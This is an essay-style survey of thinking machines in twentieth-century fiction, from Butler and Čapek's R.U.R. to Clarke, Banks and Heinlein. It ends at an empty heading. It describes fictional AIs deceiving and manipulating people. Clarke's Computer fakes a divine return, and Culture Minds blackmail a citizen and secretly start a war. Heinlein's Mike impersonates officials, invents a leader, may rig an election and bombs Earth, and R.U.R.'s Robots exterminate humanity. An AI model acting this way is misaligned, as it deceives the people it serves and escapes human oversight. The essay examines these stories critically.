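# Benevolent and hostile thinking machines in twentieth-century science fiction, and their influence on ideas about AI

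## Thinking machines in fiction before the electronic computer

An intelligent machine is one that reasons, plans and acts for itself, whether a writer calls it a robot, a computer or an AI. Authors have written about such machines since the nineteenth century, and twentieth-century science fiction gave the public its main images of them, as computers that look after people, befriend them, rule them or kill them. Novelists and film-makers established these images long before engineers could build anything of the kind. The images now appear in transhumanism (the movement that wants to use technology to take humans beyond their present biological and mental limits), the debate about the dangers of AI, political speeches, and the text from which present AI systems learn. How much the stories influenced each of these, rather than merely resembling it, has to be judged case by case.

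### Utopian and apocalyptic visions

A utopian vision is a story in which the machine makes human life as a whole better, or its makers intend it to. An apocalyptic vision is a story in which the machine ends human life, or the human order, as a whole. Both definitions depend on what happens to humanity. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is therefore not apocalyptic in this sense, because the creature kills several people but the rest of the world goes on as before. The machine's manner matters little, since a gentle machine can end the human order and a frightening one can leave people better off. A story can be both utopian and apocalyptic if the makers hope for the first outcome and get the second.

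The Greek word behind "apocalypse" means an unveiling. In Jewish and Christian writing, it came to stand for a vision of how the present world ends and what God puts in its place. The Book of Revelation describes plagues and war, then a new heaven and a new earth. In everyday English, the word now mostly means a catastrophe, with no new world to follow. Writers about machines often kept the idea of a new world, and some plainly welcome it even when no human beings live there.

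### The plots that later writers inherited

The idea that machines will evolve past their makers goes back at least to *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter Samuel Butler published under the name Cellarius in June 1863 in The Press, a colonial newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler, an English writer, spent four years in New Zealand and got hold of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived, as Tim Taylor recounts in *Babbage Meets Darwin*. Butler argues by analogy that machines descend from the lever as animals descend from simpler animals, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection, and that machines change far faster than living things. He concludes that people are building their own successors, because they keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which "will be to them what intellect has been to the human race".

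Butler expects machines to keep us as we keep horses and dogs, and to treat us well because they will need us to feed them, repair them and, above all, make more of them. He recognizes that this need may not last, since machinery already helps to make machinery and machines may eventually reproduce without us. Without that need, nothing in his argument guarantees that they would treat us well. Butler ends the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, and adds that if people find such a war impossible, their servitude has already begun.

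Butler rewrote the piece for a London paper in 1865 and again for *Erewhon* (1872), the novel that the mathematician Alan Turing would later invoke. The people of Erewhon have already fought their war against machines. A scholar's treatise convinced them that machines would supplant them, and they destroyed most of their machinery. Reviewers took these chapters for a joke at Darwin's expense. Butler denied this in the prefaces to *Erewhon*, professing "the most profound admiration" for Darwin's theory. He also objected that many people attributed the book's success to Edward Bulwer-Lytton's *The Coming Race*, a novel about a superior people underground. He replied that he had finished all but about the last twenty pages before he saw the first advertisement for the other book, and that its many small similarities surprised him when he read it. Both writers had drawn on the ideas of the same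 period, but readers assumed that one had copied the other, an easy mistake to make with this whole body of fiction.

E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) also depicts human dependence on machines, but leaves out the idea that machines evolve. *Best 1909 Adventures (7)* (Glenn, 2019) describes the story as a riposte to H. G. Wells's *When the Sleeper Wakes*, which features a technocratic underground London. In Forster's future, each person lives alone in a small hexagonal room below ground, where buttons bring food, music, baths and literature. People know thousands of others through a glowing plate and find it indecent to touch one another. They kiss the instruction manual and, in time, pray to it. Their society is vulnerable because nobody understands the Machine as a whole, since each worker knows more and more about one part of it and less about the next.

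The collapse is slow and bureaucratic. The music develops a sighing noise, a committee promises to forward the complaints, and listeners get used to the noise. Then beds fail to appear all over the world, and the committee in charge of repairs admits that the repairing apparatus is itself out of order. Finally the communication system fails, and the silence kills thousands of people who have never experienced it before. The rest die in the dark. Kuno, a rebel who has climbed to the surface, tells his mother as they die that other people are living there in the mist.

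Forster's Machine never rebels, and it is hard to tell whether it has a mind. H. Bruce Franklin, in *Computers in Fiction*, describes it as making all the decisions. That slightly overstates its role, because a human Central Committee still holds office, threatens Kuno with death and refuses him permission to be a father. But Forster writes that the Committee only announced the great changes and did not cause them, and Kuno says, "The Machine develops — but not on our lines."

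In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, manufactured workers revolt. Čapek wrote it in 1920, and it opened in Prague early in 1921 and in New York in 1922, according to Seton Hill University's page on *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Čapek's Robots predate the metal kind. The factory mixes their skin, livers and brains in vats and spins their nerves and digestive tubes by the mile. A visitor mistakes the manager's Robot typist for a human girl.

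John W. Campbell, the American who took over the magazine *Astounding* in 1937 and shaped the field as its editor, had by then written several stories about machines that outlast people. *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932) is narrated by the last machine of its type, which records the struggle for the solar system. Humans had built machines that think and work independently, and most people had become idle. When aliens invade, the machines redesign themselves in a single night until they can defeat the invaders. Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* highlights a human scientist's claim that "the machine can evolve, change far more swiftly than life" as central to the story. This is Butler's argument, with the change happening much faster. The machines do not turn on their makers, though, and a character near the end calls them "the children of men".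 In "Twilight" (1934), a traveller visits a far future where perfect machines tend cities whose few inhabitants have forgotten how anything works. In "The Machine" (1935), a benevolent computer provides everything, then leaves because it concludes that such care could ruin a people. Atari Archives' *The computer in science fiction* treats the story as an early warning of that danger.

By the 1930s, Franklin notes, fiction commonly showed people depending too much on machines or being replaced by them. SF Encyclopedia describes widespread suspicion of machines in the early science fiction magazines, but contrasts it with the optimism of Hugo Gernsback, the publisher who founded the first such magazine.

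### From a body to a position of control

In February 1946 the US Army showed reporters ENIAC, an electronic computer that weighed about thirty tons and filled a large room. Writers could now extrapolate from a real machine, and they pictured a single, enormously expensive computer, owned by a government or a big firm, to which people brought their questions. Isaac Asimov's Multivac, a computer that controls the world, belongs to this period. h2g2's *Computers In Science Fiction* points out that the idea of a computer in every home was then laughable. In 1966 Robert Heinlein imagined a single computer running the Moon, handling payrolls and bank accounts among much else. Less than twenty years later, Atari Archives counted this as a failure of prediction, since two or three computers per house by then seemed likelier.

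The typical thinking machine in fiction moved out of a humanlike body and into a room, and then into a network. This was a change of emphasis, since Forster's Machine was already a building and robots with bodies never went away. Fiction sometimes came before the real hardware. A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Ā*, serialized between August and October 1945, features a gigantic Games Machine that, according to SF Encyclopedia, assesses job applicants and assigns careers. The public first heard of ENIAC some months later, though newspapers had reported on Harvard's Mark I, an electromechanical calculator, in 1944. In Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), engineers link all the computers in the universe and ask whether there is a God. The machine replies that there is one now, and when a man lunges for the switch, lightning kills him and fuses it shut.

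Ideas about how machines acquire minds also changed. According to SF Encyclopedia, early writers tended to assume that a machine would be intelligent once its engineering worked. Later writers treated intelligence as a by-product of size and complexity, so that a computer could become conscious without anyone having designed it to.

How a machine in these stories gains power depends on its role. A robot has to seize guns, railways or a ship. A computer that runs the payroll or the air supply has power from the start, because people put it in charge for good reasons, and switching it off would also stop whatever it runs. Cold War novels about defence computers are the extreme case, since they begin with governments giving the machine control of the missiles.

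### Four questions, with *R.U.R.* as the first case

Four questions make it easier to compare machines as different as a factory-made labourer and a missile computer: what each machine's makers built it to do, how it gained power, whether anyone can stop it, and what happens to the people. The 1923 English stage version of Čapek's play covers all four in unusual detail.

In *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the play that Capek (1923) published in English, the Robots' makers disagree about their purpose. Old Rossum, the physiologist who discovers artificial living matter, wants to manufacture a man to prove that God is unnecessary. Young Rossum, an engineer, wants a cheap worker, so he removes every human feature that does not help with work, including the capacity to feel happy. By the first act, a Robot costs 150 dollars with clothes, replaces two and a half workmen and runs on three-quarters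 of a cent an hour. Harry Domin, the general manager, has a larger, utopian aim. He promises that within ten years goods will be practically free, poverty will end and everybody "will live only to perfect himself". The builder Alquist objects at once that there was some virtue in toil, and later that the shareholders never dreamed of anything except dividends. Even with the Robots massing outside, Domin still calls the work a colossal achievement.

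The Robots gain power in stages, nearly all of them through human decisions. Factories must buy Robots or lose to competitors that do. When American workmen riot and smash the Robots, people arm the Robots against them. Governments then use Robots as soldiers in a string of wars. Ten years on, the Robots outnumber humans by at least a thousand to one, and when they organise at Le Havre they seize the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. Their manifesto orders Robots to kill all mankind, preserve the factories and return to work.

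Čapek's characters argue about the cause of the revolt while they wait to die. Dr. Gall, who heads the physiological department, confesses that he secretly altered a few hundred Robots to make them more human. Domin's wife Helena had begged him to, hoping that more human Robots would not hate people. One altered Robot, Radius, leads the attack and has told her that he wants "to be master over people". Gall thinks his alterations explain the revolt. Busman, the business manager, points out that there is only one altered Robot for every million ordinary ones. He blames the number of Robots, and the customers who wanted so many, since "It's the demand that controls the output." The two explanations are more compatible than either man allows. The altered Robots supply a motive and some leaders, but without the millions of others, who are armed and run the railways, the factory would have sent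 them to the stamping mill with its other defective stock.

For years, people could have prevented the revolt by closing the factory. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, armies want more Robots and manufacturers are "ordering Robots like mad". Gall says that people would stone anyone who proposed ending production, because Robots are so convenient. After the revolt, Domin plans to build a factory in every country and make Robots of different colours and languages. He expects them to hate one another and leave humanity safe.

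As a last resort, the managers plan to trade old Rossum's manuscript for their lives, because robots cannot reproduce and only the manuscript explains how to make them. But Helena burned both copies that morning. She wanted to shut down the factory because women had stopped having children, and nobody had told her about the revolt. Busman tries to bargain with money instead. He walks out with half a billion and is killed by the fence that his colleagues have electrified.

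People were already dying out before the Robots attacked. A newspaper in the second act reports another week without a single recorded birth, which Gall connects with the Robots having made human beings superfluous. The Robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. A year later, eight million Robots have died, none will be left within twenty years, and Alquist cannot recover the formula for making more. Then he finds two young Robots, Primus and a second Helena, each of whom offers to die in place of the other. He lets them go with the words "Adam—Eve."

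That is an apocalypse in the religious sense, because it brings a new world, though it is unclear whose world it is. The synopsis printed with the 1923 edition describes mankind as "about to start afresh", but the couple were made in a factory, and the last human being is an old man alone in a laboratory.

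## A computer that looks after a perfect city: Clarke's The City and the Stars

In *The City and the Stars* (1956), by the British novelist and space travel campaigner Arthur C. Clarke, the Central Computer has run the city of Diaspar for a billion years. It has neither broken down, like Forster's Machine, nor left, like the computer in Campbell's "The Machine". The people in its care are healthy and rich, never die for good and have no wish to go anywhere else. The Earth around them has dried into desert, and as far as they know nobody lives outside the walls.

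### How Diaspar works

The Computer's memory holds a complete pattern of Diaspar, and devices that Clarke calls eternity circuits keep every wall and street true to it, so nothing decays. The machines do not wear out either. Centauri Dreams' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2013) highlights a passage in which engineers take perhaps a hundred million years to reach their ideal, "No machine may contain any moving parts". Goods appear when somebody thinks of them, and nobody has to work.

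The same method preserves the people. The city's Memory Banks hold a pattern of each citizen's body and mind. A citizen steps out of the Hall of Creation almost fully grown, and a couple drawn by lot act as parents. The newcomer spends about twenty years learning how to live in Diaspar before the memories of earlier lives return. After about a thousand years, the citizen reviews those memories, deletes the unwanted ones and walks back into the Hall of Creation, where the body ceases to exist. The pattern stays in storage, perhaps for a hundred thousand years, until the Computer makes it a new body. Only about one citizen in a hundred is alive at any moment, and since the selection keeps changing, nobody returns to quite the same society. Jeserac, tutor to the novel's young hero Alvin, boasts that this gives the city immortality without stagnation.

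Nobody leaves the city, because everyone comes into the world terrified of the outside. When Alvin takes his girlfriend Alystra to a tower that overlooks the desert, she runs back to her friends. The founders worried that a city without change might decay, so they provided a Jester, whose pranks "introduce calculated amounts of disorder into the city", and Uniques, people with no earlier lives and no fear of the outside. Alvin is one of only fifteen Uniques in a billion years, according to *The City and the Stars by Arthur C. Clarke* (Gaydosik, 2019).

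An elected Council governs Diaspar, but the Central Computer can overrule it. *The Opposition and Unity of Individualism and Collectivism in SF*, a school essay by Lou and Tong, muddles some of the plot but rightly stresses how little this leaves the Council to decide. The Council settles matters such as whether a work of art deserves a place in the Memory Banks.

Alvin escapes with the help of the Jester and the Computer. Khedron, the Jester, shows him a model of the city that can be run backwards through its past, and Alvin uses it to find an underground railway that everyone has forgotten. Alystra tries to follow them, but robots stop her and ask whether she has the Council's permission. She is sure Alvin does not have it, so she concludes that a higher authority must be helping him. The railway takes him to Lys, a land of villages where telepathic people grow their own food, bear children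 and die.

### The earlier version

Clarke had been working on this story for nearly twenty years. The first version, *Against the Fall of Night*, appeared in the magazine *Startling Stories* in November 1948 and as a book in 1953. According to his notebook dates, which he copied into a letter printed in Science Fiction Studies' *Notes and Correspondence* (1978), he began around 1937, finished a draft in 1940, rewrote it after the war and finished typing on 23 February 1946, the month ENIAC was unveiled. He sent it to Campbell at *Astounding*, who rejected it twice that year.

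In this version Alvin is an accident. According to the plot summary in Haugaard (2022), *Against the Fall of Night by Arthur C. Clarke*, the people of Diaspar are simply immortal and have given up having children, and the Keeper of the Records takes Alvin for a throwback to a bolder age. Like Forster's, the machinery runs itself, and it has done so for millions of years without anyone asking how. Alvin tells the city's aging rulers that the machines are the real rulers and that the people have become cowards. He also works out for himself the secret that leads him to a spaceship.

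About 75 per cent of the prose in the 1956 book was new, according to Neil McAleer's biography, as cited by Centauri Dreams. In his preface, Clarke credits developments in information theory, and the Memory Banks show their influence most clearly. Clarke also changed Alvin's place in the story. Alvin still believes he is outwitting his city, but the founders provided for people like him, and the Computer lets him through.

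### Whether the Central Computer is benevolent

The case for calling the Computer benevolent is that, for a billion years, the people in its care have survived and been content, and nobody has forced them to do anything.

Whether Diaspar's citizens survive being stored depends on what a person is. Jeserac expects to lose consciousness and wake in a new body, and he is right if a person is a pattern of memory and character. But if a person is a particular living body, Diaspar kills each citizen every thousand years and builds a replacement who remembers being them. Clarke treats the first view as obvious, and transhumanists later hoped to store real people's minds.

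Other writers asked who would own a store of human minds. In Frederik Pohl's "The Tunnel under the World" (1955), an explosion kills a whole town, and an advertising man copies the dead into tiny robots who relive the same day so that he can test slogans on them. The hero of John Varley's "Overdrawn at the Memory Bank" (1976) has to live inside a computer while the staff look for his mislaid body. The citizens of Diaspar are just as helpless in storage, where ninety-nine in a hundred of them are at any moment. They cannot choose when to come back, or make sure that they come back at all, but the Computer has never abused its power over them.

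Alvin also discovers that the danger outside is imaginary. Everyone in Diaspar believes that alien Invaders drove humanity back to Earth and spared it on condition that people stayed there, but the Invaders never existed. The people of Lys have lived outside the city all along without the Computer's protection.

The novel most weakens the premise about contentment. Near the end, Jeserac enters a saga, an artificial adventure that citizens experience as real, and meets a figure from the city's founding. The figure explains that the designers "redesigned the human spirit", removing ambition and the stronger passions so that people would be satisfied with what they had. People designed to be satisfied with Diaspar would be just as satisfied if it were a bad place, so their satisfaction cannot show that the Computer treats them well. The designers' choice can still be defended. Nobody chooses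 a temperament, and evolution did not make human beings restless for the sake of their happiness. If a contented nature makes for a better life, it is hard to see why it matters that an engineer supplied it.

A fairer test would be to remove the conditioning and ask again. Clarke tries something like this on two characters. Jeserac loses some of his fear and manages to look out at the desert. Khedron, whose job is to disturb the city, panics at a real disturbance and retreats into the Memory Banks early. At least one of them would rather have known, though two characters are too few to answer the question.

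Diaspar has almost no prohibitions. The founders did not need them, since citizens who cannot bear even to look outside will never ask to leave. The strongest evidence for the Computer's benevolence is that it helps Alvin leave, which a jailer would not do. But Alvin is free to leave because the founders wanted someone to do so eventually, for the good of the city. They gave Alystra no such chance. The Computer seems benevolent towards humanity as a whole but rather careless of individuals, and most of the blame for that belongs to the founders, whose billion-year-old plan it is still carrying out.

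### The false second coming

The one decision the reader sees the Computer make concerns an old robot that Alvin finds in the mountains of Lys. The robot once belonged to the Master, the founder of a long-dead religion, who ordered it to keep silent until the Great Ones, the gods of his faith, returned. Alvin brings it to Diaspar and asks the Computer to unlock its memory.

"Your order involves two problems," the Computer replies. "One is moral, one technical." The moral problem is what right the Computer has to override the one man the robot was built to obey. The technical problem is that tampering with the lock might erase the robot's memory. The Computer first checks for such a trap, using a question phrased so that asking it cannot set the trap off. It then finds that it cannot argue the robot out of its silence, so it stages the return of the Great Ones. The robot believes that its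 gods have arrived and the Master's condition has been met, so it speaks.

The critic Neil Easterbrook reads this scene as a compact example of a tension in the science fiction of the period. Once the Computer has solved the technical problem, nobody needs to answer the moral one. Easterbrook finds that technical solutions throughout the genre tend to erase traditional morality, while questions about right action keep coming back.

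The scene bears him out, though the moral problem remains in a different form. The Computer never makes the robot disobey, so in the narrowest sense it overrides nobody. But it deceives the robot about the one thing the robot cares about, and this defeats the Master's wishes as thoroughly as breaking the lock would have. In the Computer's defence, the Great Ones were never going to come, and without the trick the robot would have stayed silent for ever. The robot is still not free, however, because it now obeys Alvin.

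The founders had already used this method on the citizens. They changed what people wanted and let them believe in Invaders, so everyone stayed without being forbidden to leave. The trick on the robot reads as clever problem-solving. Clarke shows no sign of disapproving of it and moves on quickly to the spaceship that the robot can fly. A reader who has noticed the resemblance between the two tricks will find it harder to trust the Computer, which can evidently lie very well when it judges the cause to be good. It does so without hurting anybody, unlike HAL 9000, the spaceship computer that Clarke later created with the director Stanley Kubrick.

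### The Mad Mind and Vanamonde

The spaceship takes Alvin and his friend Hilvar, from Lys, to the ruins of a galactic empire. There they meet Vanamonde, a mind without a body, which knows the true history of the human race. The Empire's scientists had set out to build a pure intelligence, free of matter. Their first attempt, the Mad Mind, was insane and hated matter. It devastated much of the galaxy before they imprisoned it in an artificial star, the Black Sun. They then made Vanamonde, which is friendly, immensely powerful and, despite its age, still a child. The Black Sun will eventually fail, and then the two minds will fight.

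The same novel therefore contains a machine that looks after people and an artificial mind that nearly destroyed them. Clarke says little about why the Mad Mind went wrong, so the novel offers no theory of how minds fail, but the difference in ambition between the two projects is suggestive. The Central Computer has a fixed job in a walled city. The makers of the Mad Mind wanted an intellect without limits, and they got one with no attachment to the world they lived in. They developed Vanamonde more slowly, and it is still growing up when Alvin finds it. The people of Earth have to help raise it, and everyone else's survival may one day depend on how well they do.

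In *Ideological Contradiction in Clarke's The City and the Stars*, the Marxist critic Tom Moylan (1977) sees in the Mad Mind both capitalism's failure to control its own science and a fear of reason that no longer serves an empire. The first reading fits the plot well, as does his comparison with Frankenstein's monster. The second depends on seeing the Mad Mind as a rebel whom Clarke has unfairly portrayed as evil, and nothing it does in the story supports that.

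### What each utopia lacks

Diaspar offers freedom from work, illness and permanent death, with unlimited time for art and study. Lys offers enjoyable work, children, close friendship and love, but its people grow old. *Two Improvised Fugues* (Weimer, 2018) describes Diaspar as a "beautiful and cold utopia" and says each society badly needs some of what the other has. Clarke's ending roughly fits this view, with the two peoples in contact again and Alvin planning to restore the Earth.

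Moylan disagrees about Lys, which he sees as a perfectly realised communist utopia that Clarke has to push aside so that a restless young man can restore an empire. He calls the conflict between the two places a product of Cold War ideology, and says that the novel offered its young readers "compensation and false promises" by turning a rebel into an engineer. Clarke replied heatedly that he had finished the first version before the Cold War began, and that the conflict came from his own move from rural Somerset to London. The dates refute Moylan's claim about where Diaspar and Lys came from, but they are weaker evidence about the 1956 book, because Clarke wrote most of its prose in the 1950s. Moylan's charge that the novel tames its rebel rests largely on the Jester and the planned Uniques, which date from that rewriting.

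The quarrel continued in a later instalment of the same column, Science Fiction Studies' *Notes and Correspondence* (1978). Richard Astle defended Moylan by arguing that a text's meaning lies in how people use it, regardless of what its author intended. The journal's editor, R. D. Mullen, who by then regretted accepting the article, replied that Diaspar and Lys barely differ. He wrote that both have solved every problem except boredom and have invented pointless amusements.

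Mullen's remark is a blunt version of the usual complaint against benevolent machines in fiction, that they cause stagnation. When a machine meets every need, people lose their reasons to learn or attempt anything, and a society can stop developing without anyone suffering. Clarke absorbed the idea at twelve, when he read Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, a history of the next few billion years in which civilisations rise and then sink into lethargy. Mullen thinks *The City and the Stars* is essentially a book of that kind.

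The objection may not succeed. If the citizens enjoy their lives, anyone who makes it has to explain what is wrong with living the same kind of life for a billion years. One answer is that they are missing goods they can no longer imagine, and Clarke supports this with Alvin's discovery of love and friendship in Lys. A more practical answer is that a society that has stopped learning cannot deal with a new threat, and the Mad Mind will eventually escape.

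The demands of plot are also a reason to discount what novels suggest about such cities. The writer Jo Walton, whom Centauri Dreams quotes, observes that Clarke saw there "isn't, and can't be, any story" in the inward-looking city by itself. A plot needs somebody who is dissatisfied, so novelists will keep finding fault with happy, well-run places whether or not such places would be bad to live in. The number of stories about stagnant utopias therefore greatly overstates the evidence against them.

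### Banks's Culture, where people can leave

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks set out to imagine a machine-run society that he would like to live in. The Culture, which he introduced in *Consider Phlebas* (1987), is a civilisation of trillions of people living on giant ships and artificial worlds. Machines called Minds, far more intelligent than any human, run nearly everything. There is no money and hardly any law. People live for three or four centuries, can change sex, and can store themselves until something interesting happens.

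People can also leave the Culture. When it goes to war in *Consider Phlebas*, a faction that opposes the war breaks away. In the novella *The State of the Art* (1989), a member of a secret expedition to Earth in 1977 decides to stay there and become an ordinary man. The ship's Mind thinks this is foolish but does as he asks, even removing the improvements to his body. He dies in a street attack in New York. The Culture lets anyone leave, including people who will come to harm, whereas the Central Computer lets out only the rare person whom the founders made for that purpose.

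The Culture still engineers both its citizens and its machines. Citizens inherit altered genes and glands that release drugs on demand, and in his essay "A Few Notes on the Culture" (1994) Banks writes that the Culture designs its machines to want to live and to enjoy thinking. But citizens can have their alterations undone, and they can learn about other ways of life and try them. Their decision to stay is therefore much better evidence in favor of the Minds than anything the people of Diaspar could say in favor of the Computer.

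Criticism of the Culture appears in the novels themselves. The hero of *Consider Phlebas* fights for the Culture's enemies, religious conquerors whom he does not much like, because he thinks a society run by machines is a dead end for life. Banks writes in that novel that the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within is "the urge not to feel useless". Its remedy is Contact, the branch that meddles in less fortunate civilisations for their own good. The philosopher Joseph Heath is unpersuaded by this remedy. In "Why the Culture Wins" (2017), he argues that people with no problems left to solve take their purpose from spreading their way of life to others.

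The freedom to leave doesn't protect those who stay from manipulation, either. The hero of *The Player of Games* (1988) is a champion board-game player who has grown bored. A drone tempts him to cheat and then blackmails him, and he accepts a mission that helps to bring down a cruel empire. Only the reader learns, at the end, that the drone was working for the Culture all along. He could have refused at any point, but his handlers knew him well enough to be sure he wouldn't.

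No one with only human abilities could catch the Minds at this, and ordinary citizens cannot switch one off, so other Minds have to restrain them. In *Excession* (1996), they shun a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission, and they have given it an obscene nickname. In the same novel, a group of Minds secretly arranges a war against a brutal species that they think the Culture should have dealt with long before, and other Minds become suspicious and uncover the plot.

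## A computer that becomes a friend: Heinlein's The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress

The computer in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, a 1966 novel by the American writer Robert A. Heinlein, has a handful of friends and joins their revolution mainly because it likes them. Clarke's Central Computer, by contrast, has no favourites among the people it looks after.

The novel is set in 2075, when three million people live in tunnels under the Moon. Most are former convicts, political exiles or their descendants. A few months of low gravity alter the body permanently, so they can never live comfortably on Earth again and nobody has to lock them in. The Lunar Authority, which governs on Earth's behalf, controls their trade, ships their wheat to Earth and otherwise ignores them. It runs nearly all the colony's machinery through one big computer because that costs less than several smaller ones. The narrator,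 a repairman called Mannie, names this computer Mike, after Sherlock Holmes's brother Mycroft.

### How Mike wakes up

The Authority installs Mike to calculate the flights of unmanned freighters and control the catapult that launches them. This takes less than one per cent of his time, so the Authority keeps giving him more work and hardware, including extra memory, "associational neural nets", a supply of random numbers, and boxes that let him give orders to other computers. Mannie explains that a human brain has about ten billion neurons. By his third year, Mike has more than one and a half times as many neuristors, their electronic equivalent, and Mannie says he "woke up".

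This is an awakening, in which size or complexity alone makes a computer conscious. Mannie treats the idea as ordinary science. He reports that psychologists say consciousness arises automatically in any brain with enough connections, and he can't see that it matters "whether paths are protein or platinum".

The novel's figure for the human brain is too low. Neuroscientists now estimate that it has about 86 billion neurons, so Mike would have less than a fifth as many components. More hardware would close that gap, but the number of parts is the wrong test of consciousness. About four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to coordinate movement, and the rare people born without one are still conscious. The connections between the parts seem to matter far more.

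Heinlein partly allows for this. Mike's makers designed him to answer questions tentatively from incomplete data, so Mannie thinks Mike had a sort of free will even before anyone added more hardware. Mike also reads everything he can get, first on microfilm and then, with a new scanning camera, on paper. A machine that can guess, learn and read might well become clever as it grows. Engineers have since built artificial neural networks that gain abilities as they get larger, though a network of any size does nothing useful until somebody trains it.

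Mike's wishes are much harder to explain. He is proud, he sulks, and he has been desperately lonely. Yet Mannie says that Mike has "no instincts", no inborn traits and no human upbringing. People presumably feel lonely because their ancestors needed a group to survive, and adding memory to a freight computer would not give it that need. Mike could have learned about loneliness from books, but he could know what a feeling is like for others without having it himself.

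In *False Gods and Libertarians*, the critic Ian Campbell (2017) thinks that Mike becomes a person through conversation, which is a better explanation than his size. The Authority's programmers type commands in Loglan, an unambiguous artificial language, while Mannie talks to him in English, gossips and tells jokes. This explains well how Mike learns manners and humour, but not why he minded when the programmers ignored him, because to feel rebuffed he must already have wanted company.

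### The same event in Brown and Clarke

Fredric Brown's short story "Answer", in which a new computer announces that there is now a God, first appeared in his collection *Angels and Spaceships* in September 1954, according to Telltale Books' *Answer*. Brown gives the machine a mind as soon as an engineer connects it, and the only wish it shows is to stay switched on.

In Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1965), the world's telephone system becomes conscious. Gregory Sullivan summarises the mechanism in *Re: Singularity* (1997), a message to a transhumanist mailing list. Exchanges, computers, electronic libraries and tracking systems together reach "criticality", a word Clarke borrows from nuclear physics, and produce a strange kind of consciousness. Every telephone in the world rings. The network then behaves like a newborn baby, as the journalist John Markoff describes it, and causes chaos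 as it takes over financial, transport and military systems, apparently without meaning any harm.

The same cause produces a god in one story, an infant in another and a friend in the third. The Terminator films add a fourth result, in which the defence computer Skynet becomes self-aware and attacks humanity. These stories differ too much for size alone to determine what a machine wants. In each case the author chose the machine's character, and the awakening meant he did not have to explain where that character came from.

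Zachary Reiss-Davis (2005), in *Mycroft Holmes, the First AI*, a student page at Brown University, suggests that Mike may be the first fictional AI whose author tried to justify him scientifically. Clarke's telephone story has an equal claim, since it also appeals to a critical level of complexity. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* quotes a newspaper report that Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, credits Clarke's story as an inspiration, though what he took from it is less clear.

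### What Mike does for the revolution

By May 2075, Mike runs the telephones for the whole Moon and the air, water and sewage for several of its cities. He also handles the Authority's payroll and the accounts of many firms and banks. As a joke, he overpays a janitor by ten million billion dollars. The Authority sends for Mannie, who realises that Mike's next joke might be to leave the oxygen out of the air one night. He asks Mike to tell him about every joke in advance, and they agree that both must approve each one. Mannie also plans to charge the Authority for "correcting" the harmless ones.

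Mike's curiosity starts the plot. He asks Mannie to take a hidden recorder to a protest meeting, and when the police raid it, Mannie escapes with Wyoming Knott, a political agitator. They join Mannie's old teacher, Professor Bernardo de la Paz, and ask Mike what will happen if nothing changes. Every shipment of wheat takes water from the Moon, and Mike predicts food riots in seven years and cannibalism in nine. He puts the rebels' chance of success at about one in seven. Mannie, who has never cared about politics, joins the rebellion.

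Mike then gives the conspirators secure telephone lines and, as EBSCO notes, reads the Warden's secret files. According to SuperSummary's *The Moon is a Harsh Mistress*, they keep all their records in him, so the police have no papers to find. He raises money through a swindle and launders it through a company the rebels set up for the purpose. They use the money to build a second catapult on the open surface, where nobody notices it.

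The movement also needs a leader, so at the Professor's suggestion Mike becomes one by inventing a man called Adam Selene, whom a whole nation eventually follows. Selene is at first only a voice on the telephone. When more members need to see him, Mike gives him a face and an office on video, and even a secretary called Ursula, according to Shmoop. Mike also writes rude verses against the Authority under another name, and a respectable magazine prints a sad poem about the Moon that he writes as Selene.

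Mike keeps recalculating the odds, and he warns his friends that the odds will get worse before they get better. Jo Walton, in Reactor's *A self-aware computer and a revolution on the moon* (2010), objects that this makes no sense. A reader replied there with an example. Suppose there is a 14 per cent chance that the Warden gives in at once. If he refuses, there is a 0.19 per cent chance that the rebels seize the Moon and Earth accepts it, and if Earth refuses too, a 0.01 per cent chance that the rebels can force it to accept. The total chance of success is about one in seven. Once the Warden has refused, it drops to one in 500, and once Earth has refused, to one in 10,000.

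The reader is right that a sound forecast can fall at every stage, but Walton also has a point. Today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, each weighted by how likely it is. In the example, 0.14 × 1 + 0.86 × 0.002 gives 0.142, the starting figure. Mike can therefore say that the odds will probably get worse, because a small chance of a large improvement balances the likely fall. If he were certain that they would get worse, he should have lowered them already.

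The humans cannot check any of this. Mannie joins because of a prediction and a probability that come from Mike, who very much wants them to keep calling him.

After Earth sends troops and six of them commit a rape and two murders, riots break out earlier than the rebels planned. The colonists and Mike overpower the Warden's forces, and Mike impersonates the Warden in messages to Earth while the new government prepares. The Moon declares independence on 4 July 2076. An election follows while Mannie and the Professor are on Earth pleading the Moon's case, and both win seats. A computer handles the ballots. In a passage that Daily Kos reproduces, Mannie thinks of the janitor's cheque and wonders how many people really voted for him. The Professor says that every age has its myth, that the present one is "the will of the people", and that he and Selene have had long discussions about how to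 determine it.

Earth sends soldiers, and the colonists kill them but lose three times as many of their own people. Mike and the Professor use the battle to give Adam Selene a hero's death, with a covered body lying in state. Mike then fires rocks from the catapult at thinly populated places on Earth, each landing with the force of an atomic bomb. He announces the times and targets, but sightseers and religious groups go there anyway and die. Walton says that Mike has an orgasm when he bombs Earth, and the scene is certainly alarming, given how likeable he is.

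Earth's last attack destroys the catapult and cuts Mike off. The rebels keep firing from the hidden catapult, with Mannie working out the aim by hand, until Earth's governments give way. After the repairs, the computer does its work but never speaks again. Mannie has several guesses, including that Mike may have fallen below the critical number of parts, or may still be in there and too frightened to answer. Mannie also thinks that "nothing was hurt". If so, the first guess fails, and the same hardware that once woke up no longer does, which counts against the explanation he gave at the start for how Mike woke up.

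### Whether friendship makes a machine safe

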